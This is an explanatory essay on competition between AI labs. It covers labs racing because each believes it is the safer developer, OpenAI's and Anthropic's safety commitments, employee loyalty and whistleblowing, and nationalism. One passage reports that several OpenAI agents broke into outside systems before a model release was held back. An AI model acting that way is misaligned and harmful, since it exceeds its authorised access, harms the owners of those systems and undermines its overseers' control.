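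They also show how quickly the founders came to see DeepMind, Google's AI lab, as an opponent. In November 2015 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and shift attention to "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Less than three weeks later, on the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits. He told Musk that the recruits were saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Musk congratulated the team that afternoon and told them that "we have right on our side". By February 2016 Musk was writing that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news, and he wanted to give OpenAI "a high sense of urgency".

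Money mattered too. Altman responded to the counteroffers by suggesting that OpenAI raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, even though he thought the mission motivated them all. In the emails, the founders used their belief that they were the safer side as a reason to recruit harder and move faster. The emails don't show that they cut any safety work to catch up with DeepMind.

Not everyone agreed that OpenAI was the safer side. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted, warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to release its work openly might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led OpenAI's research, replied to his colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

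The founders later turned the same suspicion on each other. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) reports that by 2017 OpenAI's executives worried that Musk "could become a dictator". Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the founding mission and profiting from it, which they denied. The jury did not rule on the accusation because it found that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public (2026).

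Two more labs came out of OpenAI. A group of its staff left to found Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Tan cites their leaders as examples of the saviour argument, writing that Dario Amodei wanted Anthropic at the frontier to "maximize leverage" over the industry's safety standards, and that Musk presented xAI's "maximum truth-seeking AI" as a correction to OpenAI and Google. A lab that wants to influence standards has to stay close to the front but, unlike one that expects the winner to control the technology, does not have to be first.

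### Why the labs cannot all be right

If four labs each believe they are the safest, at least three are wrong. But all four have the same reason to hurry, because the saviour premium depends on what a lab believes about its rivals, whether or not the belief is true.

Suppose two labs are equally careful and each one's system has a 0.75 probability of being safe, but each lab believes the probability is 0.8 for its own system and 0.7 for the other's. If deploying costs 2 and a disaster costs 20, each lab would deploy even a worthless system to stop the other from going first, although the risk is the same whichever lab deploys. If only one lab overrates itself, it will deploy for a smaller prize than the other would, so it goes first. Tan connects this with the "unilateralist's curse", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues. When any one of several well-meaning groups can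 act alone, the most optimistic group tends to act, even if the others have good reasons to hold back.

Labs can mean different things by "safe". OpenAI's founders worried a lot about one company controlling AI, while another lab may worry more about terrorists misusing it or about systems that escape human control. Each lab could be the safest by its own standard, but it would still have to show that its victory reduces total expected harm, not just the harm it worries about most.

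Research on judgement gives some reason to distrust these beliefs. People tend to judge evidence in ways that flatter them, which psychologists call self-serving bias. Tajfel and Turner's theory implies a similar bias in favour of one's own group, so an employee who identifies with her lab may find its safety case more convincing than a neutral reader would.

An employee could overrate her own lab for reasons other than group loyalty. She sees its precautions every day but knows about a rival's mostly from its publications and accidents. She may have joined because she already thought her lab's approach was the best. If she owns shares, she also has a financial reason to believe the world needs her company to win. To isolate the effect of loyalty, researchers could give staff at several labs the same description of a set of safety practices and change only the name of the lab. If people who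 would gain nothing from a high rating still rated the practices higher under their own lab's name, group loyalty would be the likely cause.

A small bias can have a large effect when people believe the stakes are enormous. In Tan's formula, a lab will deploy a worthless system once it believes the safety gap has reached $I/D$. If the cost $I$ is 2 and a disaster's harm $D$ is 20, that gap is 10 percentage points. If $D$ is 1,000, which is closer to how someone worried about human extinction might see it, the gap is only 0.2 points, a difference too small for anyone to measure in the safety of future AI systems.

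### Whether a careful lab makes others more careful

Some labs probably are more careful than others, and a lab's belief that it is safer than its rivals can be convenient and still be true. Outside ratings can partly test this belief by comparing how much testing labs do, whether they publish the results and how well they protect their models from theft. If one lab clearly scored highest, that would undermine every other lab's claim to be the safer winner. But a lab with better practices may also be building more capable and dangerous systems, so a higher score would not by itself show that its winning would be less risky.

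Labs can also examine each other's systems. Felstead describes joint safety testing as a way to find problems that a single lab would miss, and cites a 2025 pilot between OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab can use the results to correct its view of its own system as well as its rival's.

Anthropic argues that a careful lab can influence its competitors as well as win. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that required stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. In its assessment of the policy, Anthropic (2026) writes that it hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies would have an incentive to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them. It reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies later introduced filters similar to its own to block help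 with biological weapons.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, describes safety frameworks like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. If the policy helped bring these laws about, it influenced other developers in a way that winning the race could not, because the laws apply to them whatever they think of Anthropic.

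The timing does not prove that Anthropic caused the change. Its rivals faced their own public and political pressure and might have written similar policies anyway. Anthropic also has an interest in claiming the credit. A company can publish a framework without spending more on safety or delaying a release, so the spread of these documents is weaker evidence than the spread of safeguards such as the filters.

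Even if Anthropic did set the example, that would not show that a careful lab has to be ahead. When it published the policy, most people in the field considered OpenAI's GPT-4 the strongest model. Other companies could copy the policy without losing to Anthropic first. The "race to the top" argument therefore supports having a careful company among the leading labs, but gives that company little reason to rush ahead of them.

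A lab that cares only about avoiding a disaster can also close the safety gap by helping its rivals become safer. In the example above, raising the rival's chance of being safe from 0.7 to 0.8 would eliminate the saviour premium. A lab that wants to win may prefer to keep its best safety methods to itself, so a lab's willingness to share them is a fairly good test of its motives, at least when sharing would lose it customers.

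### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI took this reasoning further in its 2018 Charter, promising to help a careful rival that was about to build artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements. It also said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build the technology safely.

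In its Charter, OpenAI accepted that another lab might be a safe winner, and promised to stop competing and help if a safety-conscious rival came close to winning. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safe enough, and a lab convinced of its own superiority would rarely find one that was. It would also have to admit that the rival was about to win. OpenAI also argued in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy for policy and safety alone would not be enough. Its staff could therefore use the Charter to justify either racing or stopping.

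A lab that stops competing to help a rival could also attract the attention of competition authorities, which worry about companies dividing up markets or restricting output. Felstead argues that the possibility of antitrust action may deter labs from working together on safety, even if the collaboration would be legal.

In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which does not repeat the promise. It lists democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could involve a delay, but it does not commit OpenAI to helping a rival finish first.

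Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. OpenAI's own documents make this less certain. The company still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, but its policy agenda from that month (OpenAI, 2026) describes the five new principles as the guide to its work. OpenAI may have dropped its promise to step aside or only stopped drawing attention to it, but in either case a rival could not safely rely on it.

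Altman's new argument is more about spreading power than about choosing the right winner. Desmarais quotes a blog post in which Altman wrote that artificial general intelligence has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. This sounds like a criticism of the saviour belief. But The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* points out that he writes about giving people access to AI and does not propose competing providers. If everyone used OpenAI's systems, OpenAI could still hold power over the technology.

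### Delaying only with a lead

Anthropic's original policy was stricter in one important way. It committed the company to pausing development and deployment, regardless of what other labs were doing, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), published on 24 February, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It makes a firm commitment to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

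- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

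If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. Its tests were less conclusive than it had hoped. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly on safety. Anthropic also thought a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more advanced models. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made the future requirements easy to meet, but thought this would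 defeat their purpose.

Anthropic also made a version of the saviour argument. It warned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the industry's pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

The safer a lab is than its rivals, the more likely its pause is to backfire. In Gan's calculation, which does not assume that one lab is more careful than the others, a catastrophe becomes less likely when one of three labs almost stops capability research. A careful lab's pause would make the world less safe only if the loss of its influence and research outweighed this kind of benefit. Anthropic may be right that it would, but it is making that judgement about itself.

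The lead condition does follow the logic of Tan's model. A lab far ahead has little reason to think that a rival will deploy soon, so fear of a disaster should make it wait. A lab with rivals close behind may expect one of them to deploy regardless of its own choice, so the same fear can push it to go ahead. The problem with the condition is that Anthropic would have to go faster to build up a lead before the commitment applied, and a competitor could release it from the commitment by catching up.

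In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, expected some people to be upset but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy. Earlier versions had also warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. By his account, the old promise was weaker than it looked, and the new version describes more honestly what the company would do.

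Max Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he blamed AI companies for the race, saying they had held up meaningful regulation for years. He argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He thought all the labs had given in to their incentives, but found Anthropic the most striking case because it had talked so much about safety.

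The new policy places some checks on Anthropic's view of itself. If the company justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, it must publish a comparison with its competitors' capabilities and safeguards. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the report. In some cases, outside experts with no financial interest in Anthropic must also review it. Anthropic must therefore state and defend its belief that it is the more careful developer, but outsiders will often know too little about rivals' unpublished work to judge whether the comparison is fair.

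Anthropic softened the lead condition in April 2026 by adding that it might pause in other circumstances too, though it describes that month's changes as mostly clarifications. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer in cases its commitments do not cover. The delay it announced in November may be an example of such a pause, since the leading American labs are usually close together and Anthropic probably did not have the kind of lead that would have obliged it to wait.

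## Loyalty inside a company: who objects, who leaves and what safety teams receive

A lab that considers itself the safer developer tends to employ people who agree. If one of them sees something worrying, she has to decide whether to say so and whether to stay.

### Leaving, objecting and keeping quiet

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). In his account, people can respond to a firm, organisation or country that is going wrong by leaving (exit) or by speaking up and trying to fix the problem (voice). Loyalty makes them less willing to leave, so a loyal member may stay and argue where another would have resigned.

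But a loyal member may also stay and say nothing. Hirschman describes both outcomes among emigrants to the United States. People who had given up a great deal to get there felt strong pressure to like the country, so they put off admitting any doubts or blamed themselves for being unhappy. Once they could no longer suppress their doubts, some objected with unusual force because they wanted the country to live up to their image of it. A researcher who gave up an academic career and argued with friends to join a lab may go through the same stages.

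This makes the theory hard to test, because both silence and a sudden outcry are consistent with loyalty. However, it does predict that loyal members will rarely leave at the first sign of trouble.

Dean and Greene, in *How do we understand worker silence despite poor conditions*, studied women clergy and women actors in Britain who routinely put up with poor conditions. They argue that the ideals of these occupations encouraged a loyalty that made silence seem admirable. An AI researcher who thinks her lab's success will protect the world could similarly believe that complaining publicly would damage the cause. But Nechanska, Hughes and Dundon (2018), in *Towards an integration of employee voice and silence*, note that silence can be either an extension of loyalty or a form of exit, so a quiet safety team may be devoted to the company or may have given up on it.

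Hirschman also distinguishes leaving a private good from leaving a public one. Customers who switch brands no longer have to care about the old one, but a researcher who leaves a lab because she fears a global catastrophe is still exposed to it. That gives her a reason to keep objecting from outside. The same exposure gives her colleagues a reason to stay, if they think they would lose influence by leaving and be no safer.

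### Bending the rules for an employer

Loyal employees may deceive people on their company's behalf, as well as keep quiet. In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (2010), Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell asked employees about acts such as misrepresenting the truth to make their organisation look good, or hiding bad news about its products from customers. Those who identified strongly with their employer were more prone to such acts if they also believed strongly in returning favours.

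Chen, Chen and Sheldon (2016), in *Relaxing Moral Reasoning to Win*, found that people who identified with their organisation did more unethical things to benefit it because they found ways to excuse their behaviour to themselves. The link was stronger among employees who thought competition in their industry was fierce. A comparable act at a frontier lab would be leaving a worrying test result out of a report to a regulator. But these studies relied on self-reports or responses to imagined situations, and people may behave differently when a real product is at stake.

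Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal measured behaviour more directly in an experiment on bankers, *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014). They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank, who had worked in banking for 11.5 years on average. They randomly assigned 61 of them to answer seven questions about their jobs, such as which bank they worked for, and the other 67 to answer questions about unrelated things, such as how much television they watched.

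Each banker then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. The bankers knew beforehand which side won, and each winning toss was worth about $20. To imitate the competition in banking, the researchers paid only those who reported at least as many wins as a randomly chosen participant from an earlier trial. They could not tell whether any one person had lied, but an honest group should win about half its tosses.

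The bankers who had answered the unrelated questions reported winning 51.6 per cent of their tosses, which is consistent with honesty. Those who had answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58.2 per cent. Honest bankers would lose about 50 tosses in every 100, so the extra 8.2 wins mean that the second group misreported about 16 per cent of its losing tosses. An estimated 26 per cent of that group cheated, which is higher than 16 per cent because many of them did not cheat on every toss.

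Cohn and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. Questions about work did not make 133 employees from other industries significantly more dishonest, nor did questions about banks have that effect on 222 students. The bankers who had thought about their jobs didn't report a stronger wish to be the best, but they did agree more strongly that social status depends mainly on financial success. A separate group of bankers did not expect more cheating from their colleagues after answering the same questions about their jobs.

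The experiment tested whether thinking of oneself as a banker brings different standards to mind. That idea fits Akerlof and Kranton's model, in which people try to meet the ideal of the category they place themselves in. The experiment did not measure loyalty to the bank, because the bankers kept the money themselves.

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment at two commercial banks, with more participants and slightly smaller prizes, and did not find the effect.

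| | Original bank | Asia Pacific bank | Middle East bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 128 | 620 | 148 |
| Prize for each winning toss | about $20 | about $14 | about $14 |
| Did the job questions bring banking words to mind? | Yes | Yes | No significant effect |
| Did the other group report more wins than chance? | No | Yes | Borderline |
| Did the job questions increase reported wins? | Yes | No significant effect | No significant effect |

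The Middle East result is easier to explain away, because the job questions may not have brought banking to mind there. Rahwan and colleagues suspect that the word puzzles they used to check this were at fault, since participants often completed "_ _ o k e r" as "cooker", a common local word for a stove. But the questions did bring banking to mind at the Asia Pacific bank, where the sample was almost five times as large as the original.

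The researchers behind the first study replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less likely to let their staff take part. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, the team behind the later study approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two, both commercial banks, accepted. The bank in the first study may have had a different culture, or its result may have been partly due to chance. The original researchers had warned against applying their result to the whole industry in a summary published by the University of Zurich.

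A lab can't assume from this research that its staff will become less honest when they think of themselves as its employees. The effect probably depends on what the lab has taught them to admire, and it could vary as much between labs as it seems to between banks.

### More than 700 signatures

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, most of the staff warned in a letter that they might leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it. Altman returned as chief executive within five days of his dismissal.

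In Hirschman's terms, the employees used voice and backed it with a threat of exit. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire them and match their pay. The episode also shows that loyalty to OpenAI could mean different things. In their letter, the employees complained that the board had told the company's leaders that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. The board's formal duty was to that mission, which is to benefit humanity. The staff were defending the organisation and its leader, although many probably thought this was also the best way to serve the mission.

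Employees also had a financial reason to sign. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. An employee with no loyalty to Altman could have signed to protect the money she expected from the sale.

Fear may also have led some employees to sign. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, told The TED AI Show in May 2024 that employees were afraid to go against him and had seen him retaliate against people. She was defending her own decision, so her account is not neutral. But an employee who refused to sign would have stood out and, if Altman returned, would have had to keep working with colleagues who had signed.

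Ilya Sutskever's signature is the clearest sign of attachment to the company. As a director, he had voted to dismiss Altman, but he then signed the letter against his own board and wrote that he had never intended to harm OpenAI. But he also owned shares and had reason to worry about his position. Comparing employees with and without much equity would normally help to separate loyalty from financial interest, but nearly everyone signed, so the two groups barely differ. The board also gave staff little detail about its reasons, so even an employee with no particular loyalty could have concluded that it had made a mistake.

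### A fifth of the computing power

Four months before the crisis, OpenAI had set up a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received close to that share. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told the magazine that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly rejected its requests for more chips. They spoke anonymously, and some may have been unhappy with the company for other reasons, but Leike had said publicly a few days earlier that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

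The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a lab's computing power later quadrupled, a fifth of the original amount would be only a twentieth of the new total.

A company can underfund safety research without being hostile to its safety team. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists several ordinary economic causes. Companies racing for market share spend too much of their research budget on other things. Safety research has high upfront costs, and rivals can benefit from the findings without paying for them. Overconfidence is also common in a young industry full of venture-backed start-ups, Trout adds. He works for a company in the AI insurance business and argues that insurers should have a larger role, but the causes he lists do not depend on that proposal.

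Identity could worsen the chip shortage if employees who take pride mainly in shipping products see a safety team as outsiders who use up chips and cause delays. One could test this at OpenAI by comparing the superalignment team's access to chips with that of other research groups that were not expected to bring in revenue soon. If all of them were short of chips, commercial pressure would be the likely cause, but if the safety team was treated worse than the others, company culture would be a more plausible explanation. OpenAI has not published the figures needed for this comparison.

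### What it cost to speak after leaving

Sutskever and Leike announced in May 2024 that they were leaving OpenAI, and the company dissolved its superalignment team. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence safely. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities before reaching a breaking point. His account matches Hirschman's sequence, in which a loyal member argues from inside for a long time and then leaves.

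Sutskever's friendlier farewell could have come from loyalty, but departing employees also had a financial reason to be polite. Vox reported that month that OpenAI asked them to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that these terms existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was worth far more than their salary.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from 2023 with his signature that contained such terms. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

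Until then, we can infer very little about former employees' loyalty from their silence. Those who could not afford to lose their shares would have kept quiet whether they still loved OpenAI or thought it was reckless. Even those who did not need the money might have feared a lawsuit. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also included promises not to criticise the company, and said that it would not enforce them.

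Daniel Kokotajlo's case is more informative because he was willing to lose money. He had worked on governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign the agreement, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. OpenAI later changed its policy and he kept the shares, but he could not have known this would happen when he refused. Refusing went against his financial interest, so something else must have mattered more to him, most likely concern about the technology or a wish to be free to speak. His choice doesn't show why others signed. They may have had less money, more debt or fewer worries about OpenAI.

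### A right to warn

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI began releasing people from these promises, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two had links to Google DeepMind. They asked companies to stop taking earned equity from people who criticise them over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also wanted protection for people who go public after other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly cover illegal acts, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

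All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously, while five of the seven former employees gave their names. If loyalty had been the main obstacle to speaking out, the current employees would probably not have signed at all. Their anonymity suggests that they were willing to criticise the company but feared the consequences for themselves, or perhaps their colleagues' reactions. With so few signatories, this is only a hint, and the letter doesn't show how many others agreed with it but decided not to sign.

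California has since granted part of what they asked for. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and prohibits developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or managers with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on what the company is doing about it. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered people who report breaches of the AI Act.

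The Californian protection is narrower than the one in the letter. It covers employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who works on training might not qualify. It also does not give employees a general right to tell the press or the public.

Whistleblower protection laws mainly reduce employees' fear of retaliation. An employee who stays quiet because she might be dismissed has less reason to do so if she trusts the courts. But an employee who stays quiet to avoid letting her team down has the same reason as before, and one who is waiting for her shares to vest still loses them if she resigns. If many more people used the protected channels after such a law took effect, that would suggest fear had been holding them back. Low use could be due to loyalty, but it could also mean that employees had seen nothing that met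 the legal standard.

### Resignations in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In his farewell letter, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not accuse Anthropic of a particular safety failure. In March, Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI over its agreement with the Pentagon.

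The resignation that drew the most attention was Jacob Coxon's, from Anthropic in September. He had spent three years on pretraining research there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself. His posts received more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees had to stay for six before any of their shares vested. He therefore left with none and could say that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Like Kokotajlo, he acted against a financial interest, because if he had stayed two more months he would have received his first shares shortly before the company's stock market debut. This was probably easier for him because he had already worked in a highly paid industry for several years. He may also have been less attached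 to Anthropic than someone who had been there since its founding.

Coxon did not claim to be revealing wrongdoing. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, Mint reports, but he expected pressure to race to force people to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also warned that excessive fear of OpenAI and China could be used to justify moving faster.

His description of the two labs resembles an insider's view of the saviour premium. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him as writing that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". This is one person's impression, and he had just resigned from Anthropic. Still, he was criticising colleagues for trusting themselves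 too much, not for caring only about money.

Some of those colleagues agreed with much of what he wrote and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for ...". Writing in a personal capacity, Samuel Marks, who works there on overseeing advanced AI, called Coxon's posts well worth reading, as LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports.

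Hubinger and Marks spoke publicly about extinction under their own names while staying at Anthropic. This suggests that senior staff there can do so without much fear. But Anthropic often warns about the dangers of AI, so an employee who does the same is partly repeating the company's message. Hubinger's admission that there was no plan went further than that message. A harder test would be whether staff could publicly oppose a particular release while the company was preparing it.

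It is also hard to know why they stayed. They may feel loyal to Anthropic, own shares in it or think they can reduce the danger more from inside. All three are reasons to stay, so an employee could easily mistake one of her own motives for another.

### Who is left after the critics go

Hirschman argued that voice is "fatally weakened" when an organisation loses its most valuable members, because they would have been the most effective at demanding change. Advocates for regions such as southern Italy similarly complained that emigration drained their best talent.

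Suppose that 30 of a lab's 100 researchers want to slow down, and half of them resign. The cautious group falls from 30 per cent of the staff to about 18 per cent. Nobody has changed their mind, but the lab's average opinion has moved towards speed. If the people who resigned were also the most respected, the group's influence falls by more than its share of the staff. Hiring may reduce that share further, since people who worry about the lab are now less likely to apply.

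There is some evidence that OpenAI lost people in this way. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 of its staff had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and that only about 16 remained. This estimate comes from a critic who had left the company, and it covers only how many people worked on safety, not how many were concerned about it. People who moved to other teams may have kept their concerns, and those who took over safety work may have been just as worried. A survey of a lab's staff before and after a wave of resignations would settle the question, but nobody seems to have published one.

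Voice does not seem to have disappeared at OpenAI, which held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised concerns. By then several of its agents had broken into outside systems, so its leaders had strong reasons of their own to listen. A public resignation can also encourage remaining staff to speak out. Hubinger and Marks did so in response to Coxon, though they may have held the same views for years.

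Critics who leave one lab often join another. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and Anthropic was itself founded by former OpenAI staff. The industry may therefore keep its cautious researchers but concentrate them in fewer companies, which could raise the overall risk even if they all continue to work on safety. In Polborn's model, the developer that most wants to win sets the level of caution for everyone. If that is right, a cautious researcher does more good at the most reckless lab than at the most careful one, provided that people there still listen to her.

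## Attachment to a nation, hostility to its rivals, and public support for racing

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he warned that people could use fear of China to justify moving faster. Someone might fear a Chinese lead because she is attached to her own country, because she is hostile to China, or because she has weighed the military risks. "National identity" tends to cover both attachment and hostility, but they can lead to different policies. Someone who only wants her country to do well can welcome an agreement that slows both countries down, while someone who also wants the rival to do badly may reject it because it helps the rival too. In the race models, hostility raises enmity directly, while attachment raises it only to the extent that a person expects her own country to suffer if the rival wins.

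### Helping one's own side without hurting the other

In a war, the same act usually helps one side and hurts the other, so it is hard to tell whether a soldier wants to help his own side or hurt the enemy. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*, designed a game to separate the two motives.

Two groups of three people play it. Each player receives 10 tokens and can do one of three things with each token:

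- keep it, which earns her 2 units of money;
- put it in a pool that pays 1 unit to every member of her own group, including herself;
- put it in a pool that pays her own group the same amount and also takes 1 unit from every member of the other group.

Whichever pool she chooses, a player who gives up a token loses 1 unit overall, and each of her two teammates gains 1 unit. A selfish player therefore keeps all her tokens. A player who wants to help her group can use the harmless pool. She has a reason to use the harmful pool only if she also wants the other group to lose money or fall further behind.

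If all six players keep their tokens, each earns 20 units. If they all give everything to the harmless pool, each earns 30. If they all give everything to the harmful pool, each gains 30 from her own group and loses 30 to the other, so everyone ends up with nothing.

Players gave almost exclusively to the harmless pool. When group members could talk to each other before playing, they gave more to that pool but no more to the harmful one. Halevy and colleagues compared this with an older game in which players also contributed, but had only the harmful pool to give to. An observer of that game might have concluded that they wanted to hurt the other group. In later games that lasted many rounds, the harmless option also significantly reduced conflict between the groups.

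Some ways of helping a country in AI, such as protecting its power grid from cyberattacks, resemble the harmless pool. A military lead is more like the harmful pool, because it is valuable only if the rival doesn't have it. If people believe that AI is a contest only one nation can win, those who love their country and those who hate its rival will support the same policy.

The result seems to conflict with Tajfel's minimal-group experiments, in which participants accepted less money for their own group to increase its lead over the other. In Halevy's game, increasing the lead cost nothing extra, but hardly anyone did it. One difference is that Tajfel's participants could only give the other group less, while Halevy's had to take money away from it.

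Weisel and Böhm (2015) found evidence that this difference matters in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*. They ran the game with football fans and supporters of political parties, who had real rivals, and added a version in which players chose between helping only their own group and helping both groups. Participants were generally reluctant to harm their rivals, but were more willing to harm a rival group defined by its moral views. Stronger enmity between the groups made participants more hostile only when they could express that hostility by withholding help.

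Both findings are relevant to AI. A lab that would never sabotage a Chinese competitor might still refuse to share a useful safety method with it, and the lab's government might forbid sharing. The case against letting China lead is often moral, as in Amodei's argument about authoritarian states, so it may weaken the usual reluctance to do harm. However, the players in these games divided small sums of money and did not have to worry about what the other group would do with a powerful weapon.

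### Patriotism, nationalism and nuclear weapons

Political psychologists similarly distinguish patriotism from nationalism. Kosterman and Feshbach (1989), in *Toward a Measure of Patriotic and Nationalistic Attitudes*, defined patriotism as attachment to America and nationalism as the view that America is superior and should be dominant. Mußotter (2023), in *On nation, homeland, and democracy*, describes how Kosterman and Feshbach tested this distinction and how later researchers assessed it.

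Kosterman and Feshbach gave a 120-item questionnaire to 194 college students, 24 high school students and 21 building contractors. The patriotism items included "I love my country", and the nationalism items included the view that other countries should make their governments as much like America's as possible. The answers fell into six clusters, two of which were patriotism and nationalism. The correlation between these two was only 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

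Support for nuclear armament had a correlation of 0.68 with nationalism scores but only 0.18 with patriotism scores. Squaring these correlations shows that support for nuclear armament shared about 46 per cent of its variation with nationalism and about 3 per cent with patriotism. Knowing how much someone in this sample loved America was therefore almost no help in predicting their views on nuclear weapons.

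*Individual Differences in Attitudes Towards Nuclear Arms Policies*, an earlier set of studies, also found that Americans who did not support a moratorium on nuclear weapons were considerably more hostile to the Soviet Union than those who did. But the non-supporters were also more willing to defer to experts, so some of them may have opposed the moratorium because they trusted officials who opposed it.

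The nuclear results have several limitations. The sample was small and mostly made up of students. Republicans scored much higher on nationalism than Democrats, and a Republican president had led the military build-up of the 1980s, so party loyalty could explain part of the link. People who think America should be dominant will also tend to want the weapons that make it dominant, so the two attitudes are partly the same opinion. Patriotism scores in American surveys tend to bunch near the top, and with so little variation between people, they can't predict much.

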